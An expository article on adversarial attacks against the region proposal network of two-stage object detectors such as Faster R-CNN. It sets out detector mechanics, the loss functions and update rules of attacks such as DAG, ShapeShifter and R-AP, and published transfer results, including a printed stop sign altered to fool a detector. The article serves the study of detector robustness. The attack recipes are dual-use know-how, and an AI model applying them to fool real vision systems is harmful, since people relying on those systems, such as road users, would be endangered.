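# Attacks on the region proposal network of two-stage object detectors

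## How a two-stage detector works and what it means to attack one

Object detection is the task of finding the objects in an image and giving each one a class label ("dog", "bus") and a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it. A two-stage detector first picks out a few hundred regions that may hold an object of any kind, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. A single-stage detector, such as SSD or YOLO, predicts classes and boxes in one pass, without first picking out regions. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the region proposal network (RPN), a small convolutional network that picks out the regions in most two-stage detectors.

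An attack on a detector alters an image in a way that a person would barely notice but that makes the detector miss objects, misplace them or report objects that do not exist. Because many detectors contain an RPN, researchers have targeted it in the hope that one altered image would degrade many detectors at once. Whether this can work depends a good deal on how the RPN connects to the rest of the detector.

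### From pixels to proposals

The detector first passes an image through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that turns pixels into features. In VGG16, one of the two backbones in Ren and colleagues' main experiments, 13 such layers shrink the image by a factor of 16 in each direction. A photograph 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, a typical size after the rescaling they apply, becomes a grid of roughly 60 × 40 positions with 512 numbers at each. Both stages of the detector work only from this feature map. The backbone's initial weights come from training on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, which was already standard practice in 2015.

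The RPN slides a 3 × 3 window over the feature map. At each position, the window responds to a patch of the photograph about 228 pixels across, and the RPN evaluates nine anchors, which are predefined boxes centred on that position. The anchors combine three areas (128², 256² and 512² pixels) with three aspect ratios (1:1, 1:2 and 2:1). The 60 × 40 map therefore has 21,600 anchors, which the paper rounds to 20,000. For each anchor, the RPN outputs an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any class, and four box offsets that move and resize the anchor.

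Write $(x_a, y_a, w_a, h_a)$ for the anchor's centre, width and height and $(x, y, w, h)$ for those of the predicted box. The offsets are

$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \quad t_y = \frac{y - y_a}{h_a}, \quad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a}, \quad t_h = \log\frac{h}{h_a}.$$

The network outputs the $t$ values, so at run time the detector inverts the equations:

$$x = x_a + w_a t_x, \quad y = y_a + h_a t_y, \quad w = w_a e^{t_w}, \quad h = h_a e^{t_h}.$$

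Suppose a 256 × 256 anchor is centred at (400, 300) and the RPN outputs offsets of 0.10, −0.05, 0.30 and −0.20. The centre moves to 400 + 256 × 0.10 = 425.6 across and 300 − 256 × 0.05 = 287.2 down. The width becomes 256 × e^0.30 ≈ 345.6 and the height 256 × e^−0.20 ≈ 209.6. The resulting box is wider and flatter than the anchor, and slightly higher and further to the right.

The exponential matters for attacks because it lets modest errors in the raw size offsets produce absurdly sized boxes. Adding 1 to $t_x$ moves the box by one anchor width, 256 pixels. Adding 1 to $t_w$ multiplies the width by e, from 346 pixels to 939, nearly the full width of the photograph, while subtracting 3 from the original $t_w$ shrinks the width to 17 pixels. The detector clips any box that extends past the image border.

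A proposal is an adjusted anchor together with its score. Many proposals cover the same object, so the detector removes overlapping ones with non-maximum suppression (NMS). It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The anchor above and the box it became have an IoU of 0.64. NMS keeps the highest-scoring proposal, deletes every other one whose IoU with it exceeds 0.7, and repeats this on the rest. About 2,000 proposals remain, and the detector passes on only the 300 with the highest scores, or about 1.5% of the original anchors. The objectness score therefore determines both which of several overlapping boxes NMS keeps and which of the remaining boxes the detector passes on.

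RPN training also uses IoU to label anchors. An anchor is positive if its IoU with a ground-truth box (one drawn by a human annotator) exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. Any other anchor is negative if its IoU with every ground-truth box is below 0.3, and the training loss ignores the rest. The offset part of the loss covers only positive anchors. The RPN still outputs offsets for background anchors, but it is not trained to predict them, so their values are not meaningful.

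### From proposals to detections

Girshick (2015) designed the second stage earlier the same year, in *Fast R-CNN*, for proposals from a separate algorithm. For each proposal, a pooling layer divides the matching part of the feature map into a 7 × 7 grid and keeps the largest value in each cell, channel by channel. The example box covers about 22 × 13 positions on the map, so each of the 49 cells covers roughly 3 × 2 positions. The output is the same size for every proposal, as the fully connected layers that follow require.

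Those layers output a probability for each of K classes plus one for "background", and four offsets per class, now relative to the proposal. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes, this makes 21 probabilities and 80 offsets for every proposal. A final round of NMS, separate for each class, removes duplicates and leaves the detections. The second stage does not add regions that the RPN missed, so attackers describe the RPN as a bottleneck.

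The RPN and the second stage use the same backbone features. Ren and colleagues designed the detector this way for speed. Because the feature map is already computed, the RPN accounts for only about 10 of the total 198 milliseconds. To make the two stages share features, they trained the detector in four steps. They first trained an RPN, then used its proposals to train a second stage with its own backbone. Next, they froze the second stage's convolutional layers and retrained only the RPN's own layers on top of them. Finally, they retuned the layers that only the second stage uses.

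The RPN takes its input from the shared backbone, so a perturbation to the image can lower the RPN's objectness scores only by changing the backbone's output. The second stage pools its features from that same output. When detections fail after an attack on the RPN, the cause could therefore be bad proposals or bad features within them, and the final score alone is not enough to tell which.

*DetectorDetective*, a tool by Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, displays a Faster R-CNN's internal maps for a clean image and an attacked copy side by side. In one photograph of a kite, the damage begins before the RPN: a backbone map responds only to the kite on the clean image, but to scattered patches of sky on the attacked one. The RPN's objectness map shows the same scatter, and the detector reports several objects in empty sky. In a second example, the attack displaces the box around a train. A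 backbone map looks much the same in both versions, while the RPN's offset map differs clearly. This doesn't establish that the damage is specific to the RPN, because the backbone map has fine resolution and the offset map belongs to the coarsest level, so the coarse backbone features may well have changed too. Both examples are hand-picked and compared by eye.

The network predicts the coordinates of the proposals, but one training method in Ren and colleagues' released code treats them as constants when it backpropagates from the second stage. If an attacker differentiates the final detection loss through such code, the gradient reaches the pixels through the pooled features but omits how the pixels affect the box coordinates. A loss on the RPN's own scores and offsets avoids this problem.

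### What the related detectors share

*R-FCN* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2016) keeps the RPN and the 300 proposals but changes what comes after. In a Faster R-CNN with the 101-layer ResNet backbone, ten layers process each proposal separately. R-FCN moves all of that computation before the pooling step. Its last layer produces a grid of score maps for each class, with one map per part of the object (top left, top centre and so on). Pooling takes each part of a proposal from the corresponding map and averages the results, with no trained layer afterwards. The RPN branches off after the fourth stage of the ResNet and pooling happens after the fifth, so the two share most of the backbone but use different feature maps.

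Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, replaced the single feature map with a pyramid of maps at several resolutions. To build it, they enlarge each coarse map and add it to the next finer one. A single RPN head, with the same weights throughout, runs on every level. Each level has anchors of one size, from 32² pixels on the finest to 512² on the coarsest, in three aspect ratios. On the 1000 × 600 photograph this comes to roughly 150,000 anchors in place of 20,000. The second stage reads the same pyramid (apart from the coarsest level, which only the RPN uses) and chooses a level from the size of the proposal:

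$$k = \left\lfloor 4 + \log_2\frac{\sqrt{wh}}{224} \right\rfloor.$$

For the example box, $\sqrt{wh}$ is about 269 and $k$ is 4. If an attack shrank the width to 17 pixels, $k$ would be 2. So in a pyramid detector, a wrong box size also makes the second stage use the wrong feature map.

Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN to predict object outlines. He, Gkioxari and colleagues (2017), in *Mask R-CNN*, call the first stage of the two detectors identical. The second stage gains a branch that predicts a pixel mask, and its new pooling layer interpolates between grid positions instead of rounding to the nearest one. Mask R-CNN uses 300 proposals with a single-map backbone and 1,000 with a feature pyramid. For convenience in their comparisons, He and colleagues trained the RPN separately unless they stated otherwise, with the same backbone architecture but no shared features. In a detector built that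 way, each stage has its own copy of the backbone, so the point about shared features holds only loosely.

All these detectors share a design, but their weights differ. A Faster R-CNN on VGG16 and one on ResNet-50 each contain an RPN trained on its own backbone's features, so a perturbation computed on one is not guaranteed to affect the other.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed so as to make a network's output wrong. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, write the problem for image classifiers as follows. Given an image $x$ with true label $y$, and a loss $J$ that grows as the prediction gets worse, find the altered image $x^*$ that solves

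$$\max_{x^*} J(x^*, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The constraint lets each pixel change by at most $\epsilon$. Attacks on the RPN have the same form and differ mostly in their choice of $J$. An output loss is computed from the RPN's scores and offsets, while a feature loss is computed only from intermediate feature maps.

Maximising $J$ takes its gradient with respect to the pixels, and computing that takes the weights of some network. The network whose gradients the attacker uses is the surrogate. In a white-box attack the attacker has the weights of the model under attack, so that model can serve as its own surrogate. In a black-box attack the attacker lacks those weights, computes the perturbation on a different model and relies on transfer, the effect that a perturbation made on one model has on another. (Some black-box attacks send the target a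 large number of queries instead. Dong and colleagues consider this impractical and do without queries.)

A "black-box" attack may target a detector that is similar to the one used to compute the perturbation or very different from it. In *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) took RPNs from five Faster R-CNN detectors with different backbones and used the term only for their test on R-FCN. But if "black-box" means that the perturbation is computed without the target's weights, the term also applies when a perturbation computed on the VGG16 detector is tested on the ResNet-50 detector, even though those two are much more alike than the VGG16 detector and a single-stage detector would be.

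The simplest method takes one step:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

Every pixel moves by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. This treats $J$ as roughly linear around the image, which fails when the step is large. The iterative version takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) writes it with an explicit clipping operation that pulls any pixel which has strayed too far back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value:

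$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_x^\epsilon\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}.$$

The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD) when it starts from a random point near $x$ (*Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, 2020). Vellaichamy and colleagues used PGD on the kite. Other attackers, including Li and colleagues, scale the whole gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, so pixels with larger gradients change more.

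Iteration beats the single step on the surrogate and tends to transfer worse. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the steps chase local peaks of the loss that exist only in the surrogate. Their remedy is a running sum of past gradients, with a decay factor $\mu$. Writing $d_t$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at step $t$, the update is

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

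With $\mu = 0$ this is the plain iterative attack. If a pixel's scaled gradient is +1, +1, −1, +1 over four steps, the plain attack moves the pixel forward three times and back once, for a net change of $2\alpha$. With $\mu = 1$, the running sum is 1, 2, 1, 2. It stays positive despite the one negative gradient, so the momentum attack moves the pixel forward at every step, for a net change of $4\alpha$.

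Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on ImageNet, using the classifier Inception v3 as the surrogate. The one-step attack fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images, and the two iterative attacks, with and without momentum, fooled it on 100%. On a different classifier, Inception v4, the success rates were 28.2% for the one-step attack, 22.8% for plain iteration and 48.8% for iteration with momentum. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes one wrong label, but a detector makes thousands of predictions per image, so the gain from momentum may not be the same size.

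### Measuring the damage

Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). For each class, they sort all detections on the test images by confidence. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a ground-truth box of that class reaches a chosen threshold and no higher-scoring detection has already been matched to that box. At each point in the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over all classes. A stronger attack lowers mAP further.

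The IoU threshold matters, particularly for attacks on box offsets. The unadjusted anchor has an IoU of 0.64 with the example box, so if an object exactly filled that box, the anchor would count as a detection at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. PASCAL VOC uses 0.5. COCO, a larger benchmark with 80 classes, averages mAP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Li and colleagues report mAP at 0.5 and 0.7, and their VGG16 Faster R-CNN scores 59.2% and 47.3% respectively on clean images.

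Those baselines can't be compared across papers. Ren and colleagues report 41.5% at the 0.5 threshold for a VGG16 Faster R-CNN on COCO validation images, almost 18 points below the figure from Li and colleagues, who used another implementation and a random subset of 3,000 images. The drop from each paper's own clean baseline is safer to compare. It can still understate some kinds of harm, because false detections that rank below every correct one do not lower mAP, however many there are.

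### Measuring the distortion

An attack that may change the image more will usually do more damage, so a drop in mAP means little without the distortion limit. Two limits are common in work on RPN attacks. One is the $\epsilon$ above, the largest change allowed at any pixel, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The other is peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure from image compression that depends on the root-mean-square (RMS) change over the whole image:

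$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMS}} \text{ decibels (dB)}.$$

Higher PSNR means less distortion. Li and colleagues set a minimum PSNR of 30 dB because lossy compression typically produces values between 30 and 50 dB.

An attack that changes every pixel by the full 15 out of 255 has an RMS change of 15 and a PSNR of 20 log₁₀(17) ≈ 24.6 dB. A PSNR floor of 30 dB allows an RMS change of 255/10^1.5 ≈ 8.1. The first attack therefore has nearly twice the amplitude that the 30 dB floor permits, and about three and a half times the squared error, so comparing it by mAP alone with an attack held to that floor would give it an unfair advantage.

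A per-pixel limit of 15 guarantees a PSNR of at least 24.6 dB, and the actual PSNR is often higher because pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign don't reach the limit. But a minimum PSNR doesn't guarantee that the change to every pixel is small. If an attack changes only 1% of the pixels, each by 80, the RMS change is 8, which just satisfies a 30 dB minimum, although a person might easily spot the altered pixels.

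PSNR also depends on how an attack changes the colour channels, because Li and colleagues compute it on luminance, the weighted sum of red, green and blue that represents brightness. If an attack moves all three channels by 15 in the same direction, luminance also moves by 15 and PSNR stays at 24.6 dB. If the three directions are independent, the changes partly cancel, and the same per-pixel change gives a PSNR of about 28.1 dB with the standard weights.

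## Why spoiled proposals spoil the detections

The argument for attacking the RPN is that it is a bottleneck. If the RPN passes on no box close enough to an object for the second stage to recognise it, the detector misses the object, however clear it is in the photograph. Hosang, Benenson and colleagues (2015) state in *What makes for effective detection proposals?* that, for proposal methods in general, the classification stage cannot recover an object that the proposals missed.

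A detector's recall cannot exceed the recall of its proposals, which is the share of true objects that at least one usable proposal covers. Proposal recall also limits average precision, because the area under a precision-recall curve that stops at a recall of 0.7 is at most 0.7. If an attack leaves usable proposals on only 700 of the 1,000 dogs in a test set, average precision for dogs cannot exceed 70%, even if every remaining detection is correct.

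On clean images, missing proposals are rarely the main problem. When Hosang and colleagues added every ground-truth box to a Fast R-CNN's proposals, giving each object a perfect one, mAP rose only from 67.8% to 71.2%. An attacker could lower mAP by much more than that by spoiling the proposals, since a detector with no usable proposals would score zero.

### How bad the proposals have to be

Ren and colleagues measured how worse proposals alone affect detection accuracy. They trained a Fast R-CNN on boxes from an older algorithm, Selective Search, and then froze it. At test time they gave it boxes from an RPN with a separate backbone, so changing the proposals did not change the second stage's features. The scores are mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007, in per cent.

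| Boxes given to the second stage | 100 boxes | 300 boxes | 1,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring proposals | 55.1 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Random proposals, scores ignored | 44.6 | 51.4 | 55.8 |
| Anchors without their offsets | – | 52.1 | 51.3 |

Ignoring the scores lowered accuracy by 5.4 points with 300 boxes but barely changed it with 1,000, probably because many of the roughly 20,000 adjusted anchors land on the same object. If 200 of them fit a given dog well enough to detect it, a random sample of 100 boxes would miss all 200 about 37% of the time, a sample of 300 about 5%, and a sample of 1,000 almost never.

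Hosang and colleagues also tested boxes chosen without using the image. They drew 1,000 boxes per image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the positions and shapes of objects in the training set. A Fast R-CNN retrained on such boxes reached 50.8%, compared with 60.4% with the best real proposal method. Retraining raised the score on these boxes by only 0.8 points.

On these figures, an attack that only turned the RPN's output into noise would lower a detector's mAP by perhaps 5 to 10 points, though the drop might be larger on COCO, whose images contain more and smaller objects. Yet the perturbation that Li and colleagues computed on the RPN of a VGG16 Faster R-CNN cut that detector's mAP on COCO from 59.2% to 5.1%. Noisy proposals are unlikely to explain a drop that large. Either the proposals were systematically wrong, with objects ranked below background or boxes pushed well away from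 them, or the perturbation also damaged the backbone features that the second stage uses.

### Proposals pass by rank

The RPN passes on a fixed number of top-ranked proposals, so no objectness score by itself guarantees that a proposal is kept or dropped. A later reimplementation, *An Implementation of Faster RCNN with Study for Region Sampling* (2017), uses the same rule.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the rule. After NMS, an image has 2,000 proposals left, and the RPN passes 300 of them to the second stage. One of the 2,000 is the best box on a dog.

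| Effect of the attack | Dog's score | Boxes that score higher | Dog's rank | Passed on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Dog's score falls | 0.30 | 149 | 150 | Yes |
| Dog's score falls further | 0.05 | 620 | 621 | No |
| Dog's score falls and background scores rise | 0.30 | 450 | 451 | No |
| Every score falls to a tenth of its value | 0.095 | 4 | 5 | Yes |

A score of 0.30 means that the RPN rates the box as more likely background than object, but the second stage still receives it unless 300 other boxes outrank it. An attack designed to push object scores below a fixed value can therefore succeed at that without removing any objects. Raising background scores can also make background boxes outrank object boxes, which is the idea behind attacks on ranking.

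An object's best box can usually fall many places in the ranking before the RPN discards it. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, keeping the top 100 boxes instead of the top 300 lowered mAP by only 1.7 points, so most of the objects that the detector could find must have had a usable box in the top 100. With a limit of 300, such a box has to fall more than 200 places to be discarded. In some images NMS leaves fewer than 300 boxes, and the RPN then keeps all of them whatever their scores.

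NMS also makes the attack harder. Without an attack, the dog's highest-scoring box suppresses its close neighbours. If the attack lowers only that box's score, one of the neighbours outscores it and survives instead. The attacker therefore has to lower the scores of the whole cluster, which is probably less difficult than it sounds because neighbouring positions of the RPN's window cover much the same features.

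### What the second stage can repair

The second stage corrects each box again, so a proposal can fit its object loosely. Suppose the example box from the previous section, 346 pixels wide, fits a dog exactly. If an attack adds 0.25 to the offset $t_x$, the box moves 64 pixels sideways and its IoU with the dog is still 0.69. If the attack adds 1, the box moves 256 pixels and the IoU falls to 0.15.

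The second stage will probably still label the first box "dog" and move it most of the way back, but reject the other one. When Ren and colleagues trained their detector on COCO, they counted a proposal as background if its IoU with every object was below 0.5, so the second stage learned to reject boxes with an IoU of 0.15.

Hosang and colleagues measured this repair by scoring a Fast R-CNN before and after its box correction, with 1,000 proposals from each of several methods. Proposals from the Bing method often reach an IoU of 0.5 with an object but rarely go much higher. Correction raised Bing's mAP from 37.3% to 49.0%, while MCG, whose boxes fit more tightly, went from 58.1% to 60.3%. The repair is substantial but incomplete, as Bing was still 11 points behind MCG. Correction helped much less when the proposals were small image segments, raising mAP from 15.4% to 20.3%. The second stage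 has little information to use when a box covers only a fragment of an object, and it cannot detect an object that has no box.

An attack on box offsets thus has to move the boxes a long way. When Ren and colleagues removed the RPN's offsets entirely and used the unadjusted anchors as proposals, accuracy fell by 4.7 points with 300 boxes.

### What detectors share

Papers on these attacks often call the RPN a shared or common component. This can mean that every detection in one detector depends on the same RPN, so a single perturbation can spoil all of them. It can also mean that many detectors use the same RPN design, though with different weights. According to *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016), half of the submissions to COCO's detection server by November 2016 were reportedly based on Faster R-CNN in some way. Different detectors' backbones may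 also compute similar features, since developers usually start from weights trained on ImageNet.

A white-box attack needs only the detections of one detector to depend on that detector's proposals. Whether a common design or similar backbone features make the same perturbation work on another detector has to be tested. Li and colleagues argue that an attack on the RPN suits black-box use because mainstream two-stage detectors all rely on a few standard RPNs. But the perturbation that reduced the VGG16 detector to 5.1% reduced a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN only from 59.5% to 47.9%.

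Within one detector, every detection depends on the backbone and the second stage as well as the RPN. Attackers have done a great deal of damage by targeting the second stage's labels.

### DAG: attacking the labels of many proposals

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which tries to make the second stage misclassify every proposal on an object. For each image, DAG picks a random rule that replaces each class with a wrong one (all dogs become buses, say). Let $f_c(X, t_n)$ be the raw score of class $c$ for proposal $t_n$ in image $X$, with true class $l_n$ and wrong class $l'_n$. DAG minimises

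$$L = \sum_n \left[ f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n) \right].$$

At each step, the attack selects the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, adds up their gradients, and rescales the sum so that the largest change to any pixel is 0.5. It stops when no correctly classified proposals remain, or after 150 steps. On average, it needed 47 steps for a detector with the small ZF backbone and 41 for one with VGG16.

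DAG can fail because it takes its list of proposals from the clean image. As the perturbation grows, the RPN produces different boxes, and the second stage may classify those correctly. Older proposal methods are similarly unstable. Hosang and colleagues found that changing a single pixel could shift the boxes of most methods they tested, though they did not test an RPN.

Xie and colleagues dealt with this by attacking many more boxes. They raised the RPN's NMS threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the perturbation, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. They kept only the boxes with an IoU above 0.1 with an object and a score above 0.1 for its true class. With boxes this dense, any new box is likely to be a few pixels from one that DAG has already attacked, and the wrong label tends to carry over to it. In their tests, the attack grew stronger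 as they raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9.

Xie and colleagues' DAG attack cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 58.7% to 3.6% with a ZF backbone and from 69.1% to 5.9% with VGG16. The average distortion they report corresponds to a PSNR of roughly 57 dB for ZF and 61 dB for VGG16, which is far less distortion than Li and colleagues allow with their 30 dB minimum. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, mAP fell by less than half a point, so the damage depends on the pattern of the perturbation and not only on its size.

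A strong white-box attack therefore does not need a loss on the RPN's outputs, though its perturbation may still disturb the proposals through the shared backbone. If attacking the RPN has a particular advantage, it must be something other than white-box strength, such as transfer.

How well DAG's own perturbations transfer depends heavily on the backbone. The table gives the mAP, in per cent, of each attacked detector (columns) under perturbations computed on detectors trained on the combined 2007 and 2012 VOC images ("07+12").

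| Perturbation from | ZF, 07 | ZF, 07+12 | VGG16, 07 | VGG16, 07+12 | R-FCN, ResNet-50 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 61.1 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| ZF, 07+12 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 64.6 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 74.7 |
| VGG16, 07+12 | 56.1 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 3.4 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| Sum of both | 13.2 | 2.1 | 28.9 | 4.3 | 63.9 | 67.3 |

The perturbation from the ZF detector lowered another ZF detector's score by 46 points but lowered either VGG16 detector's score by less than 5, although all four detectors contain an RPN of the same design. Some of the transfer between the two ZF detectors could come from their overlapping training images. When the ZF detectors were trained on separate images, the drops were smaller but still large, from 56.0% to 25.4% in one direction and from 58.7% to 30.4% in the other.

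Adding the two perturbations together improved transfer to R-FCN. The sum also changes the image more than either perturbation alone, so some of the gain may come from the larger distortion. Shuffled sums had almost no effect, so distortion without the right pattern doesn't explain the gain.

Xie and colleagues also applied DAG to semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel with a class and have no RPN. On a set of 687 images, a perturbation from a VGG16 segmentation network lowered the VGG16 Faster R-CNN from 68.9% to 56.3%, while one from the ZF Faster R-CNN lowered it only to 66.6%. In this comparison, sharing a backbone helped transfer much more than sharing a detector design. However, DAG does not target the RPN, so an attack that does might behave differently.

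### ShapeShifter: refreshing the proposals at every step

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, also attacked the classification of proposals, with a printed stop sign that a Faster R-CNN should label as something else. The changes to the sign are plainly visible, but a person would still recognise it. Write $x_o$ for the original sign and $\tanh(x')$ for the altered one (the function keeps pixel values within range). $M_t(x')$ is a background photograph $x$ with the altered sign pasted in at a random size, angle and position $t$. For a wrong class $y'$, they solve

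$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[ \frac{1}{m} \sum_{r_i \in \mathrm{rpn}(M_t(x'))} L_i\big(M_t(x'), y'\big) \right] + c\,\|\tanh(x') - x_o\|_2^2.$$

The sum runs over the $m$ proposals, and $L_i$ is the classification loss for proposal $r_i$. A smaller $c$ allows a more conspicuous sign. Averaging over backgrounds and positions is meant to make the pattern work from many viewpoints.

NMS has no useful gradient, so in ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues run the RPN forward at each iteration and treat the boxes that remain after NMS as constants while they differentiate the classification loss. DAG uses one dense list of boxes from the clean image, whereas ShapeShifter gets a new list each time the stop sign changes and doesn't need extra boxes. ShapeShifter's gradient doesn't account for how changes to the pixels move or remove proposals, but Chen and colleagues found the approximation good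 enough in practice.

From a moving car, the researchers filmed a sign altered so that the detector would label it a person, next to an unaltered sign that the detector found in every frame. Over 405 frames, the detector labelled the altered sign a person in 190, labelled it correctly in one, and detected nothing there in the other 214. Missed detections were the most common outcome even though the attack had no term for objectness. The second stage can cause a missed detection on its own if it gives no class enough confidence (at least 30% in this test). A missing object is therefore weak evidence that an attack removed its proposal.

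Chen and colleagues also ran other detectors on 15 indoor photographs of each printed sign. For the "person" sign, a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone still found a stop sign in all 15, while SSD with a MobileNet-V2 backbone, which has no RPN, found one in only two. The same SSD found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of a sign with a different adversarial pattern, so its failures weren't simply due to being poor at detecting stop signs. Sharing the surrogate's Inception-V2 backbone didn't predict failure either, since an SSD with that backbone found a stop sign in 11 of the "person" photographs. With one sign per pattern, these counts can't establish what drives transfer, but they don't support the idea that having an RPN makes a detector easier to attack.

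### Following a perturbation through the detector

Examining a detector's intermediate stages helps distinguish a lost proposal from a wrong label. DetectorDetective, a tool from Vellaichamy and colleagues, lets users follow an attack through the five levels of a feature pyramid, the RPN's maps at each level, and the boxes and labels from the second stage. The RPN passes on at most 1,000 boxes, and the second stage reports at most 100.

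In the kite and train examples described earlier, the attack added or displaced boxes. In a third example, the box around a bear stays in the right place, but the detector labels the bear as a dog after the attack. At the coarsest level, the objectness map looks much the same before and after the attack, with a strong response to the large object in the centre. At the finest level, the response around the bear's nose is weaker after the attack, which Vellaichamy and colleagues connect with the wrong label.

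The change in the fine objectness map probably did not cause the error. The finest level's 32-pixel anchors are too small to propose a whole bear, and the second stage takes its features for large objects from coarser levels. The RPN evidently still proposed the bear, since the final box is correct. The error more likely arose when the second stage classified the features inside that box. Counting the objects that still have a well-fitting box among the proposals the RPN passes on would be a more direct check. Ren and colleagues recommend proposal recall for this kind of diagnosis, but caution that it is only loosely related to the final mAP.

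## Attacks on proposal scores and box offsets

Li and colleagues' attack on the RPN, Robust Adversarial Perturbation (R-AP), is meant both to lower the objectness scores of proposals that overlap an object and to change their offsets so that the boxes no longer fit. The attacker needs the weights of an RPN and its backbone, but not those of any second stage. Li and colleagues call the attack universal because it should degrade many models, but each image still needs its own perturbation.

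### How R-AP computes a perturbation

R-AP attacks only proposals that might lead to a correct detection. The indicator $z_j$ equals 1 if proposal $j$ has an IoU above 0.1 with some ground-truth box and an objectness score $s_j$ above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Proposals with $z_j = 1$ are called positive. The attack must update this selection as the image changes, because it stops when no positive proposals remain.

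The IoU requirement is loose. In the earlier example, the box that moved 256 pixels sideways had an IoU of 0.15 with the dog, so the second stage would probably reject it, but R-AP would still count it as positive and push it further. Computing the IoU also requires ground-truth boxes. An attacker without annotations could use the detector's output on the clean image instead. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2019) suggests this for a later attack.

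The label loss acts on the scores of the positive proposals:

$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum_j z_j \log s_j.$$

The logarithm of a score falls as the score falls, so minimising this loss lowers the scores. Li and colleagues modelled it on earlier attacks against class labels. Their own addition was the shape loss, which acts on the four box offsets:

$$L_{\text{shape}} = \sum_j z_j \left[ (t_{x,j} - \tau)^2 + (t_{y,j} - \tau)^2 + (t_{w,j} - \tau)^2 + (t_{h,j} - \tau)^2 \right], \qquad \tau = 100{,}000.$$

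Minimising the shape loss pushes every offset towards 100,000, far beyond any real offset. For a 256-pixel anchor, a horizontal offset of 100,000 would move the box 25.6 million pixels to the right. The target therefore serves to increase the offsets, which are not meant to reach it.

R-AP adds the two losses, takes the gradient of the sum with respect to the pixels, and rescales it to a fixed length. Writing $I_n$ for the image after $n$ steps, the update is

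$$g_n = \nabla_{I_n}\left(L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{shape}}\right), \qquad I_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(I_n - \lambda \frac{g_n}{\|g_n\|_2}\right), \qquad \lambda = 30.$$

The clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. A photograph of 1000 × 600 pixels has 1.8 million colour values, so a step of length 30 makes a root-mean-square change of only about 0.02 per value. The iterative scheme follows that of DAG, the attack by Xie and colleagues on the second stage's labels.

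The attack ends after 210 steps, or earlier if no positive proposals remain or the PSNR falls below 30 dB.

### Which loss does the work

Li and colleagues don't report how much each loss contributes to R-AP. The formulas allow an estimate, but it is an inference about the published method rather than a measurement.

The RPN computes each objectness score from an unbounded number $u$, the logit, through the sigmoid function $s = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. The gradient of the label loss with respect to the logit of a positive proposal is

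$$\frac{\partial \log s}{\partial u} = 1 - s.$$

A proposal with a score of 0.99 gets a gradient of 0.01, while one with a score of 0.41 gets 0.59. The label loss is therefore weakest on the highest-scoring proposals, which are most likely to reach the second stage. Its gradient grows as the score falls, but R-AP drops a proposal from the loss once its score falls to 0.4 or below. An attacker could instead minimise $-\log(1 - s)$, whose gradient is $s$. For a proposal at 0.99, that gradient is about 99 times as large as the label loss's.

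Rescaling the gradient removes part of this problem. If every positive proposal had a score of 0.99 and R-AP used only the label loss, the gradient would be small, but the step would still have a length of 30. However, rescaling doesn't change the relative sizes of the contributions to the gradient, so a proposal at 0.99 still has little influence on the step when other proposals have lower scores or another loss has a much larger gradient.

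The shape loss has a far larger gradient. For each offset it is

$$\frac{\partial (t - \tau)^2}{\partial t} = 2(t - \tau) \approx -200{,}000,$$

because ordinary offsets are tiny compared with $\tau$. The label gradient of a positive proposal is never more than 0.6. For the two losses to have equal influence on the pixels, the logit would have to respond to pixel changes over 300,000 times as strongly as an offset does. This is implausible, since the RPN computes both from the same hidden layer, with one further layer for each.

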